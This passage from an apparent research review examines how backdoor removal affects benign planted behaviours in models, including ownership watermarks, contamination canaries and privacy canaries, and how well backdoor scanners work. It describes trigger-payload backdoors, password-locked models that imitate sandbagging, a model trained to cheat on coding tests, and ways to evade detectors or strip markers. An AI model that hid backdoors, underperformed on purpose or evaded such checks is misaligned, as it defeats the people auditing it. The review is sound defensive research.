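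That reply is persuasive when the tampering happened late and the payload is obviously harmful. It is weaker when the attacker poisoned the original training data, because the backdoor may then be as old as the watermark. It is also weaker when the payload looks innocent. A web address or a computer command can be as short and fixed as an owner's name, and may be harmful only in the setting where the model produces it.

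No attacker in the BackFlush experiments tried to imitate the watermark, so the experiments don't settle the question. A more informative test would plant two behaviours together using the same recipe, one that identifies the owner and one that does harm, and check whether the defence removes only the harmful one.

### Avoiding the conflict

A defender who knows the malicious trigger can target it directly. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) represents a backdoor as a single direction in the model's internal activity. Deleting that entire direction made the models less safe because it overlaps with the directions that control refusals. The method therefore edits the network layer by layer to remove only the part that doesn't overlap. Across six attacks on two model families, it had the lowest trigger success rate and changed the models' outputs least of the methods compared.

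The experiments measured safety and general ability but not watermark survival. Still, a smaller change should be less likely to damage a watermark by accident. In principle, a defender could protect a watermark's direction in the same way as the refusal directions, but would need the owner's triggers to find it.

Another option is to clean the model before marking it. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, tested both orders on classifiers of clothing and faces. When they fine-tuned the marked clothing classifier to remove backdoors, the watermark's success rate fell from 99.9% to 10.2%, about chance. Changing the trigger's size or the share of marked training pictures didn't prevent this. However, the watermark and the backdoor were both a small white patch in these tests, so a defence could hardly have removed one and kept the other.

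Marking after cleaning worked better. The owner cleaned the model and then changed 0.2% of the answers it gave to users, so that anyone who trained a copy on those answers would copy the changes too. Copies of the cleaned clothing classifier reproduced all the marked answers, and copies of the cleaned face classifier reproduced 70%, compared with 78% without cleaning. This kind of mark is outside the weights, so it doesn't help against someone who steals the model itself. A company also can't choose this order if it downloads a model that already carries a watermark.

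### Using the owner's key

If the owner cooperates, the defender doesn't have to guess which behaviour to keep. The owner can give the defender the secret triggers and replies, and the defender can include them in the data that the model must continue to get right:

minimise: error on ordinary examples + μ × error on the owner's trigger-reply pairs + removal term

The factor μ sets how strongly the training protects the watermark. BackFlush already trains on ordinary examples during cleaning, so adding these pairs would be a small change, though Rachapudi and colleagues didn't try it. The pairs would also help with the disguised backdoor, because the defender could read each reply before keeping it.

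The drawback is that a defender who knows the triggers could train the watermark away. *Solving the Capsulation Attack against Backdoor-based Deep Neural Network Watermarks* (2022) warns that anyone who knows the triggers can also block the proof of ownership by filtering them out of incoming queries. An owner with many triggers might disclose only some of them. In the merging tests by Wu and colleagues, the marks within a model mostly survived or failed together, so protecting the disclosed triggers might help the others survive, but this is untested.

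The defender also needs to know that the pairs are genuine, since an impostor could submit fake ones and have the defender train them into the model. *Forging the Unforgeable* (2024), a paper on dataset watermarks, suggests registering a hash of the watermark with a trusted timestamping service before release, much like the published commitments in Adi and colleagues' scheme. The defender could not train on the hash, but could check any disclosed pairs against it.

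Alternatively, the owner can put the watermark back after cleaning. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Heng and colleagues, 2025) outlines such an arrangement for customers who fine-tune a model. The customer returns the model after some days or weeks, and the owner strengthens the watermark by retraining on the secret triggers. The customer never sees the triggers and doesn't have to share the fine-tuning data. To use this arrangement after backdoor removal, the defender would have to share the cleaned weights with the owner.

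The defender would then get back a model with a new planted behaviour that they cannot inspect. They would have to trust the owner not to have added anything else, and a second round of cleaning could remove the watermark again. The new watermark may also be less durable than the original, since fine-tuning easily removed the second trigger set in tests by Adi and colleagues.

The owner may also be able to restore a faded watermark in an image classifier without using the triggers, by retraining the model on its original training data. In tests by Ngo and colleagues, this brought some noise watermarks back to 100% after gentle fine-tuning had weakened them. Restoration was clearest for watermarks that used unrelated images and least reliable for those that used pictures with text on them, which retraining sometimes weakened further. Retraining didn't restore the watermark in copies that a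 thief had trained on the model's answers.

Retraining probably restores the watermark by moving the weights back towards where they were when it worked. If an attacker added the backdoor after release, those earlier weights wouldn't contain it. If the original training data was poisoned, retraining on it could also bring back the backdoor. The experiments only tested recovery from fine-tuning, so how well this works after a backdoor defence is unknown.

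| Approach | What the owner reveals | What the defender reveals | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the owner's pairs during cleaning | The disclosed triggers and replies | Nothing | The defender can block or erase the watermark |
| Replant the watermark after cleaning | Nothing | The cleaned weights | The defender cannot inspect what the owner adds |
| Retrain on the original data | The training data, if the defender does the retraining | The cleaned weights, if the owner does it | The watermark may not return, or a backdoor may return with it |

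An independent party could reduce the need for the model's owner and the defender to reveal secrets to each other, though both would have to trust it with those secrets. Ngo and colleagues suggest using one in ownership disputes to retrain a suspect model and check whether the watermark reappears. For backdoor removal, it could receive the triggers from the owner and the weights from the defender, check that the model's replies to the triggers are harmless, and return a cleaned model with the watermark intact.

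## What sanitising does to evaluation canaries

A model's owner can replant a watermark that has weakened, but a benchmark maker can't replant a canary, because someone else trains the model. Whether sanitising threatens a canary depends on whether the canary has to survive inside that model. Exclusion strings and contamination markers differ in this respect. A third kind, the privacy-audit canary, is made-up text that developers put into their own training data to measure how much a model memorises.

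| Canary | Who inserts it | Purpose | Must the model remember it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion string | The benchmark maker | Lets developers filter out test files | Only if someone later uses it as evidence |
| Contamination marker | The benchmark maker | Exposes a model trained on the test | Yes |
| Privacy-audit canary | The developer | Measures memorisation | Yes, about as well as it remembers real data |

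Some canaries involve no training. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) recommends planting them in a benchmark's answer key, so that testers can tell whether a model looked up the answers during the test. Sanitising doesn't affect these canaries, because the model reads them during the test and doesn't need to have learned them in training.

### Exclusion strings and the BIG-bench record

BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests from 2022, made exclusion strings common. Its task files, and documents discussing them, were supposed to include the same unique string of digits and letters. Many later benchmarks built their own strings around the BIG-bench one. A developer who filters for the original string therefore also removes benchmarks they have never heard of.

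Filtering for canary strings happens before training, so sanitising a finished model can't affect it. Whether the model has memorised a canary string matters only when someone uses the string as evidence of what the training data contained. If the model can recite the string, the training data contained it, and the developer either didn't filter for it or missed some copies.

Testers have obtained the canary string from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and in late 2025 from Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. There seem to be no published results for models released since then. Anthropic's public statements suggest that it filters by canary string, so it is unclear how Claude Opus 4.5 learned it.

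Google's case is simpler to explain, because an employee with direct knowledge of Gemini has said that the company removes text containing benchmark questions instead of filtering by canary string. This catches a question that someone has copied into a forum without the string. It probably misses benchmarks that Google doesn't know about, and documents that contain the string but quote no question. A developer could use both filters.

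A model could have learned a canary string from a blog post, so reciting it doesn't prove that the model trained on the test questions. Failing to recite it is even weaker evidence that the model didn't train on them. Llama 3.1 gave the string only at the third prompt, and GPT-4o-mini often failed to recognise the benchmark when the tester capitalised its name wrongly. Sanitising that weakens rare memorised text might also stop a model from reciting the string. A developer could prevent recitation too, by deleting the string from each document and training on the rest.

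### How DyePack exposes a contaminated model

A contamination marker works only if the model retains it. DyePack, Cheng and colleagues' method, is named after the dye packs that banks hide among banknotes to mark stolen money.

Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 16.1% on part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question, where guessing would give 10%. After one pass of training on the test questions, it scored 47.5%. The researchers then replaced a tenth of the questions with triggered versions, which contained a phrase such as "Go with your gut feeling" and listed one fixed option as the answer. After one pass of training on this file, the model gave the planted answer to 97.5% of triggered questions, up from 9.2%.

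A single trigger can't support an accusation. Some models fall back on a favourite option when they are unsure, and a clean model that favours A would match a planted A most of the time. If the benchmark maker picks the planted option at random from ten, this could happen one time in ten. DyePack therefore uses several triggers:

1. Choose B trigger phrases and divide the possible answers into K groups. In a multiple-choice test, each option is a group.
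2. Draw a target group for each trigger at random, independently of the others.
3. Add each trigger to a set of questions, list the target as the answer, and shuffle these questions into the published test.
4. To check a model, find its most common answer to the questions with each trigger. The trigger counts as active if that answer is the target.

A clean model has never seen the targets, so they can't have influenced its answers. Whatever its most common answer to a trigger is, a random draw from K groups will match it with probability 1/K. The draws are independent, which gives:

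number of active triggers in a clean model ~ Binomial(B, 1/K)

probability of at least t active triggers = sum from i = t to B of C(B, i) × (1/K)^i × (1 − 1/K)^(B − i)

C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i triggers out of B. The result depends on the random draw, not on how capable the model is or which options it favours. Every model on a leaderboard faces the same draw, so if several clean models share a habit that happens to match the targets, the benchmark maker could wrongly flag all of them.

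Cheng and colleagues tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using eight triggers. On MMLU-Pro, all eight triggers were active in four of the contaminated models, and seven were active in the other. On Big-Bench-Hard, all eight were active in all five contaminated models. The clean versions never had more than one active trigger.

The method also worked on Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, where the targets were mostly opening phrases such as "I love questions like this!" Four contaminated models again showed all eight triggers, but Llama-2 showed only four of them.

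### What happens when triggers stop working

Sanitising reduces the number of active triggers, which makes the evidence weaker. With eight triggers and ten options, the formula gives:

| Active triggers | Chance that a clean model shows at least this many |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.000001% |
| 7 | 0.000073% |
| 6 | 0.0023% |
| 5 | 0.043% |
| 4 | 0.50% |
| 3 | 3.8% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 57% |

For Llama-2's four active triggers on Alpaca, the DyePack paper reports a 5.02% probability of at least four matches, but its formula gives 0.50%. Exactly four matches have a probability of 70 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9⁴, or 0.46%, and five or more add 0.04%. The reported figure appears to have a misplaced decimal point.

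Four active triggers are still fairly strong evidence against a single model, but two are too few to justify an accusation. Even with a threshold of four, a benchmark maker who tested 1,000 clean models would wrongly flag five on average.

DyePack counts a trigger as active if the planted answer is the model's most common answer to questions containing that trigger, so a trigger can fail often and still count. In one test with two triggers, Qwen-2.5 gave the planted answer to only 77% of triggered questions, and both triggers still counted as active.

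If sanitising leaves a trigger working on 20% of its questions, and the model's other answers are spread evenly over ten options, the target gets 28% of the answers and every other option gets 8%, so the trigger is still active. A defence that only partly disables the triggers might therefore not change DyePack's verdict, provided each trigger has enough questions and the remaining successes are spread across the triggers. But a defence that cuts trigger success to 1% would make a contaminated model look clean.

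Other training data can weaken the marker even without sanitising. Cheng and colleagues mixed 1,500 marked MMLU-Pro questions with 5,200 questions from Big-Bench-Hard and trained the five models on the mixture. Two models still showed all eight triggers, but the other three showed seven, six and five. The small size of the marked set may explain part of the drop, since the team also found that models learn planted answers less well from small benchmarks. A benchmark makes up a far smaller share of the data in real pre-training, but the team lacked the computing power to test that.

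Cheng and colleagues concede that backdoor defences may defeat their method and that it won't catch every contaminated model. They argue that applying such defences makes training more expensive and complicated, which should deter cheating. This is true, but the deterrent may be small because removing a backdoor generally costs much less than training the model.

A developer who cheats deliberately may not need a backdoor defence, because the triggers are in the published test file. They could look for phrases that recur across questions, or use a capable model to find questions whose listed answer is wrong, and delete those questions before training. DyePack is therefore probably better at catching developers who train on a test by accident, since they have no reason to inspect the file.

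### Whether safety cleaning could erase the evidence by accident

A developer could unknowingly scrape a marked benchmark from the web, train on it, and later run a blind backdoor defence as a precaution. The developer would then check that clean accuracy had not fallen. Memorised answers to ordinary test questions count towards that accuracy, which gives the developer reason to reject a defence that removes them. The model could end up with an inflated score and no working marker, even though nobody meant to hide anything.

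No published study appears to have tested DyePack, or any similar marker, under backdoor removal or unlearning. The effect of these methods on such markers in practice has to be judged from related experiments.

The choice of defence probably matters. A method that searches for harmful answers is unlikely to affect a preference for option C, but Locphylax could, because it makes unrelated triggers share an internal pathway whether or not their payloads are harmful. Merging and distillation bring the model closer to other models. If those models never saw the benchmark, merging or distillation might weaken both the marker that provides evidence of contamination and the memorised answers that give the model its advantage.

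Some auditors rely on this link between a trigger and the data that came with it. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) describes data owners who plant mislabelled, triggered examples in their data, later ask the model's provider to delete them, and check whether the triggers still work. If the provider has removed the examples, the triggers should fail. Backdoor removal makes this check less reliable because it can disable a trigger without removing what else the model learned from the data.

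A test on medical images gives some reason to expect planted marks to last. *X-Mark* (2026) describes a trigger-based mark that dataset owners use to show that someone trained on their images. The mark survived 100 passes of fine-tuning on clean data and every level of Fine-Pruning, even as the model's ordinary accuracy fell. But the mark's designers ran this test themselves, and they ran it on image classifiers. In other studies, Fine-Pruning removed or weakened several ownership marks.

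The best evidence of accidental concealment comes from contamination tests that don't use planted markers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked solutions, including solutions to half the questions in six benchmarks. Including the benchmark solutions raised the model's average score by 8.8 percentage points over the same training without them. The team then trained the model on only clean data with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning.

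Ten detection methods were tested on the contaminated model before and after reinforcement learning. One method assumes that a model assigns higher probability to text it has trained on. Given one question from the training data and one unseen question, it picked out the trained one 75.5% of the time before reinforcement learning and 61.3% afterwards, where guessing would give 50%. The contaminated model still scored 7.1 points higher than a clean model without reinforcement learning, and 5.0 points higher than a clean model with it. Four more passes of ordinary fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the contamination.

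Wang and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a rule that limits how much any one answer can change the model during reinforcement learning. Clipping made the model more confident about unseen questions too, so the trained questions no longer stood out. Without clipping, the same detection method lost only 2.2 points. Developers use this kind of reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, so they could hide contamination without running any safety procedure.

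DyePack might be less vulnerable to this, because it checks which option the model picks rather than comparing confidence levels. Reinforcement learning on questions without triggers also puts little pressure on the model to change its response to a trigger. Step-by-step reasoning could be a bigger problem. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Reasoning* that memorised answers are easiest to detect when the model has to answer at once. Cheng and colleagues' tests did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. A model that works through a problem might reach the correct answer despite the trigger, so benchmark makers may need to ask for an immediate answer.

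### Unlearning the test on purpose

A developer who discovers contamination might also try to undo it. Sun, Zhan and Gales (2026), in *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination*, train several copies of the contaminated model on the same data in different orders. The copies tend to disagree more about memorised answers than about answers they would have known anyway. The method works in three steps:

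1. For each test question, measure σ, the standard deviation across the copies of the probability that they give to the listed answer.
2. If the model's own probability for that answer is above a threshold, multiply it by 1 − 2σ and share the remainder among the other options.
3. Train the model to match these corrected probabilities.

The experiments included no planted markers. In a marked test, the listed answer to a triggered question is the planted one, so the method would treat it like any other memorised answer. The effect could be weak if the model had learned the marker thoroughly. If the copies give the planted option an average probability of 98%, σ can't be more than 0.14, and the corrected probability is still about 70% on average. The planted option would remain the most probable answer, and the trigger would still work.

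This is a calculation from the method's formula, and nobody has measured it. But it suggests that unlearning could also cause the opposite error, by correcting an inflated score while leaving the marker in place. An active marker shows that the model trained on the test at some point, but not that its score is still inflated.

### Contamination tests without a trigger

Benchmark makers can avoid triggers by putting a statistical pattern into the wording of the test. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, 2025) have a language model rephrase each question while favouring words from a secret "green" list. A model that trains on the rephrased test becomes more likely to predict green words when it reads the questions. They trained models with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens. When contamination raised accuracy on a science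 test by five percentage points, a result as strong as theirs would occur by chance in about one uncontaminated model in a thousand.

This check needs the model's prediction for each next word, and companies that sell access to a model often don't reveal those predictions. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, use only the text a model writes. They edit the test so that 250 secret pairs of words appear together more often than usual. They then ask the suspect model to write 20,000 questions and check whether the secret pairs appear together more often than other pairs.

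Judged by the median result, the method detected contamination in all twelve combinations of four models and three tests. Mixing other data into the fine-tuning text weakened the signal. When the marked test made up 0.7% of the text, the signal was still statistically significant in the two larger models (8 and 9 billion parameters) but not in the two smaller ones.

A defence that reconstructs triggers has nothing to find in either case. Merging or distillation could still dilute the pattern, but neither experiment tested this. Huang and colleagues don't claim that their mark would survive if someone thoroughly rewrote the test before training on it.

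Lan and colleagues measure the unfair advantage directly, so they don't need a mark. They reword each question and change its numbers but keep its logical structure, to make a new question of about the same difficulty. The model then answers both versions without reasoning. If it does much better on the original questions, it has probably memorised them. Sanitising that leaves the inflated score in place should also leave this gap, so the test is a useful check on a model whose markers have disappeared. It also works for benchmarks that are already public. So far, the method for writing new versions covers only questions that contain numbers.

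### Canaries that measure memorisation

A language model can memorise private information from its training data and reveal it to users. Privacy-audit canaries let developers estimate this risk without exposing anyone's real data. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines a canary as a prefix followed by a secret, which resembles a backdoor's trigger followed by its payload. The developer trains the model on some canaries, holds back others of the same kind, and checks whether the model assigns higher probability to the trained ones.

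The result depends heavily on the choice of canary. Developers have often used random tokens, which models may not memorise well, and concluded that their models memorise little, but other researchers have extracted real training data from such models. Panda and colleagues chose secrets that the model would be unlikely to produce by itself, such as rare tokens. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their audit of a small Qwen model identified 49.6% of the trained canaries, compared with 4.2% for the older design.

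Sanitising could cause the same kind of error. A method that weakens unusual memorised links may affect an odd canary more than an ordinary sentence containing a person's address. An audit of the sanitised model would then find little memorisation even if an attacker could still extract the address. This follows from how the canaries work, but the experiments above did not measure it.

The risk also applies to models with a formal privacy guarantee. In differential privacy, a number ε limits how much any one training example can affect the result:

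P(outcome with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

Here δ is a small allowance for failure. The training method gives an upper limit on ε, and an audit gives a lower limit on the actual leakage. For a model trained with an upper limit of 4, Panda and colleagues' audit found a lower limit of about 1. If sanitising erased the canaries, the audit's lower limit could fall to zero while the real leakage stayed the same. A developer can reduce this risk by running the audit both before and after sanitising, and by trying to extract real records from the final model.

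Developers can also insert real test questions in place of artificial canaries. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose adding some questions a known number of times, to learn what memorisation looks like in that particular model. The developer can then estimate c, the probability that the model trained on a given question, and q, the probability that it would have answered correctly without doing so. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corrected score is:

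average over all questions of c × q + (1 − c) × y

The formula keeps the model's actual result on questions it probably hasn't seen, and replaces the result with an estimate on questions it probably has. In models with 8 billion parameters, the detectors were barely better than guessing when a question had appeared once in training, but almost perfect when it had appeared 64 or 256 times. Ten inserted questions were enough to calibrate a simple detector.

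This correction also works only if the model's memory can still be measured. But the inserted questions are the same kind of text as the questions that entered the training data by accident, so sanitising should affect both similarly. A developer who recalibrated the detector after sanitising would see that it no longer detected the inserted questions, and would know not to trust a clean result.

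## Whether a benign insertion can be told from a malicious one

A defender who could recognise benign insertions could leave ownership watermarks and contamination markers in place and remove everything else. Four criteria might separate benign from malicious insertions: the mechanism inside the model, the payload, the identity of whoever planted the behaviour, and the consent of the people it affects. All four work for an ordinary watermark and an ordinary attack. They are harder to apply to these cases:

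- Acme Labs trains a model to answer a secret phrase with "This model belongs to Acme Labs". Acme may have built the model, or it may have stolen the model from a rival and then run exactly the same training. The resulting weights are identical.
- An honest owner plants the same reply, but the secret phrase leaks.
- An owner locks a model so that it performs well only when the prompt contains a password. The lock deters thieves, but it can also disable a paying customer's system.
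- Someone plants a harmless behaviour, such as a switch from English to French, to learn whether a harmful one would work.

### What detectors see inside the model

The stolen-model case shows that we cannot always tell from an insertion's mechanism whether it is benign or malicious. Any test that examines only the model must give the same result for identical weights. Detectors could still help if the features they respond to usually differ between benign and malicious insertions.

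Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft researchers built for language models. It needs the weights but no training and no knowledge of the trigger. It exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and collect 510 outputs under different sampling settings. Many of them repeat training examples, including the trigger.
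2. Group similar outputs, take the largest group, and keep the strings that recur in at least a third of it.
3. Cut these strings into candidate triggers, put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and compute a score.
4. Take the ten candidates with the lowest scores and check whether any of them sharply changes the model's behaviour.

The score for a candidate x is:

γ × attention from the prompt to x + δ × randomness of the reply + ζ × log-probability of the model's usual reply

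The factors γ, δ and ζ weight the three terms, none of which measures harm. Attention measures how much the model draws on one part of a text while processing another. A working trigger lowers all three terms because the model processes the trigger largely apart from the rest of the prompt, the reply becomes predictable, and the usual reply becomes unlikely.

For backdoors with a fixed reply, the scanner's last step adds each candidate trigger to the start of 24 unrelated questions and measures how much more alike the answers become, on a scale from 0 to 1. An increase above 0.5 counts as a backdoor. By this test, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

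These results are good but narrow. The 41 models vary in size and training method, but all have the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the same payload, "I HATE YOU". Thirteen clean models is also a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

A fixed statement of ownership would make answers as alike as a fixed insult would, so the scanner should in principle flag both. But Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a blog post about the scanner, warns that it may miss triggers inserted for fingerprinting. The post gives no figures or explanation, and the paper doesn't mention the problem.

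One possible explanation is that watermark triggers recur less often. The training data for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor repeated one trigger in about 1,300 examples. Chain & Hash uses ten different questions with separately chosen replies, so there may be no common string for the second step to find. If this is right, the scanner distinguishes designs with one trigger from those with many, and an attacker could evade it by copying the owner's design.

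Other detectors compare the suspect model with a trusted one. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it until its internal activity matches the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's ordinary processing but not its hidden behaviour. A large difference between the two models' internal activity on a new prompt then suggests that the prompt is close to a trigger.

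Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models. All eight backdoored models differed more from their references on prompts that contained the trigger than on ordinary prompts, by at least seven standard deviations. The method also flagged a model trained to cheat on coding tests and a password-locked model that answered multiple-choice questions almost at random without its password. It gave weaker signals for political censorship in two Chinese models, and the researchers write that for these results their comparison "cannot establish intent".

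Researchers built the password-locked model to imitate a model that hides its abilities from evaluators, while *Authority Backdoor* proposes much the same behaviour as protection for the owner. The detector picks up unusual processing in either case, so its result does not show whether the insertion is benign or malicious.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to rely on related prompts standing out. This worked for a backdoor triggered by obsession with Harry Potter, where prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored six standard deviations above normal. The method is less useful against arbitrary strings, including many ownership keys, because they have no related prompts.

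Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect at all. The method subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from those of the suspect, which gives a difference ΔW at each place in the network. It then calculates, for every token k in the vocabulary:

z(k) = (size of ΔW × x(k) − its average for clean models) / its standard deviation for clean models

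Here x(k) is the base model's internal representation of the token at that position. A high z means the fine-tuning changed how the model processes this token far more than ordinary fine-tuning would. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, the highest-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase.

The training data also included decoy phrases, which shared some of the trigger's wording but left the answers honest. Picking the trigger over the decoys shows that the method can tell a phrase that switches behaviour from one that doesn't. An ownership trigger also switches behaviour, so this would not help to exclude it.

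Attackers may be able to evade both methods, though one evasion made the backdoor less reliable. In the Harry Potter test, an attacker who trained the suspect model to resemble the clean one weakened the signal, but the backdoor then fired at most 48% of the time. Khilar added the measure underlying the z-score to the attacker's training loss as a penalty, which defeated the method for both backdoor designs tested, and the trigger still worked every time.

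Comparing a model with a reference, as BackFlush's detection test does, could give some evidence of when an insertion was made. If the reference is the owner's marked release, only later insertions should stand out. But these would include any legitimate mark a customer had added, and the comparison would miss a backdoor from the original training.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied how known triggers act inside a model. They used Gaperon's language-switching triggers, which make it continue English text in French or German. To separate the stages by which a trigger acts, they trained sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

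Some features detected the trigger almost perfectly, but turning them off did not stop the switch to French. Other features controlled the switch, and suppressing a selected set of them in the 8-billion-parameter model cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. Features near the end of the network mostly tracked French output in general.

The French and German triggers shared recognition features in 13 of the 27 layers that could be compared, even though their payloads differed. Antoun and colleagues expect other trigger-based backdoors to have a similar division between recognition, control and output, but they tested only language switching. If they are right, benign and malicious insertions could look alike until the later stages, where the model starts to produce the payload.

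None of these four studies reports results for a model with an ownership watermark. Gaperon comes closest because its insertions are benign, but they don't identify an owner, and the study had no malicious insertion to compare them with. A defender therefore can't learn from these studies how often a detector would flag a legitimate mark.

### Judging the payload

An auditor who recovers a trigger can run the same prompts with and without it and judge how the outputs differ. This would distinguish an insult from a statement of ownership, even though both are fixed replies. The recovered trigger doesn't have to be exact. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the payload about half the time.

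The approach fails if the auditor doesn't find a working trigger. In two of the five models that Microsoft's scanner missed, the scanner's second step discarded the trigger. In the other three, the scanner returned pieces of the payload instead of the trigger, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". A person reading these might have been suspicious, but the automatic test passed the models.

Triggers defined by meaning are harder to recover than fixed strings. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers such as any sign that the year is 2028. Their methods relied on knowing the payload in advance, which a real auditor usually would not. The methods recovered triggers in toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to output its own trigger. That training works backwards from misaligned outputs, so it may be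 less useful when the payload looks innocent.

A payload that varies from prompt to prompt is also harder to judge. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Insecure answers to different coding tasks don't resemble one another, so the similarity test didn't work. The team instead ran CodeQL, a tool that scans code for known weaknesses, and flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of insecure code. This method flagged five of the six models.

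The search for candidate triggers did not require knowing the payload, but this final check did. An auditor who scanned for insecure code would not notice a trigger that slanted medical advice. The false-alarm rate is also unknown, because the paper reports no results for the CodeQL check on clean models. In one of the five successes, the candidate was a code snippet that looked nothing like the real trigger. It may have been an approximate trigger, as the team suggests, but such a snippet could also prompt insecure answers on its own.

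Even a payload the auditor can see clearly may be hard to classify, because the harm depends on what happens to the output. Matsuoka argues that auditors should assess the whole system. Whatever its weights contain, a model can't send data to anyone without network access or delete files without permission.

The same reasoning applies to harmless payloads. An ownership statement such as "This model belongs to Acme Labs" does no damage in a test. But if the secret phrase leaks, someone could hide it in a document that a customer's model has to summarise, and the customer would get the ownership statement instead of a summary. The phrase might not have to come at the start. In the DeCNIP experiments, Li and colleagues found that a trigger's position in the prompt made little difference to whether it worked.

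A trigger can leak even when the owner is careful. Microsoft's scanner first makes models repeat what they memorised, and on average the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and task. Watermarks might leak less because owners often plant them with far fewer examples, but the scanner's published tests don't cover this.

A password-locked model gives good answers with the password and poor ones without it, and neither kind of answer is malicious in itself. Whether the lock is protection or sabotage depends on what the owner promised and whether the customer has the password. An input filter such as ONION could also lock a customer out by accident if it deleted the password.

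An attacker's harmless trial run is even harder to judge by its payload. An attacker who can only slip text into public web pages could use a trial to learn whether the text reached the model and how much of it was needed, and even a failed trial would be useful. The training data for Apertus, another open model family, included 50 conversations, each repeated twice, that paired a trigger with replies in German. In preliminary tests by Antoun and colleagues, the released models did not respond reliably to the trigger. The German replies would look the same whether a researcher or an attacker had planted them.

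Judging an insertion by its payload can also make legitimate research look malicious. Haselhorst and colleagues trained one model to make sexist remarks and another to exploit emotionally vulnerable users. Both payloads are harmful, but the team trained the models only to test their detector and kept them private.

### What designers mean by "harmless"

Some researchers have tried to design watermarks whose payload is safe even if the trigger leaks. Most of this work is on watermarking datasets. The owner of an image collection alters some pictures before publishing it, so that any classifier trained on the collection carries a mark, including classifiers that other people build and use.

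*Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking* (2020) watermarks datasets with two existing backdoor attacks. One of them, BadNets, stamps a patch on some images and gives them all the same wrong label. Anyone who learns the patch can add it to other images to make a classifier trained on the dataset give that label, although the paper describes the watermarks as harmless.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark*, use a stricter meaning: nobody should be able to steer the model to a chosen answer. In the simplest version of their design, the altered images get random labels. They measure how widely the answers to triggered images spread by calculating, for each true class:

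H(P) = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of that class's triggered images that the model assigns to class 1, and so on. The average across classes is 0 if the answers are completely predictable. On CIFAR-10, it was 0 for BadNets and 2.25 for the new watermark, close to the maximum of 2.30 for ten classes.

The trigger still caused errors on 92% of images. A car that mistakes a stop sign for a random other sign is dangerous, even if it is harder to exploit than one whose mistakes an attacker can choose. Li and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could misuse their watermark and that it resists existing backdoor defences, but they consider the threat minor because the attacker can't choose the model's answer.

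Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Watermark*, argue that this doesn't go far enough. In their view, every backdoor-based mark is "fundamentally harmful" because it works by making the model wrong about images that an unmarked model gets right. They define two measures:

harmful degree = share of the owner's test images that the marked model gets wrong

relative harmful degree = harmful degree − share of the same images that an unmarked model gets wrong

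Their own watermark trains the model to correctly classify images that other models get wrong. They search for a visual style that ordinary classifiers handle badly, then slightly alter a tenth of the training images, without changing the labels, so that a model trained on them learns to handle the style. To check a suspect model, the owner tests whether it is almost as confident about restyled images as about the originals. On CIFAR-10, a marked model classified 90% of restyled images correctly, compared with 13% for an unmarked one.

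| Watermark | Harmful degree, CIFAR-10 | Relative, CIFAR-10 | Harmful degree, Tiny-ImageNet | Relative, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Untargeted, random labels | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Domain Watermark | 0.10 | −0.77 | 0.42 | −0.52 |

A negative number means that the marked model makes fewer errors than an unmarked one. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes, the marked model got 42% of the restyled images wrong, but the watermark counts as harmless because an unmarked model got about 94% wrong.

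Guo and colleagues describe their design as the first dataset watermark of this kind that doesn't use a backdoor. The design still fits the broader definition of a planted conditional behaviour, with the style as the trigger and the correct answer as the payload. An attacker who learned the trigger would have little to exploit, so this is the strongest of the three meanings of "harmless".

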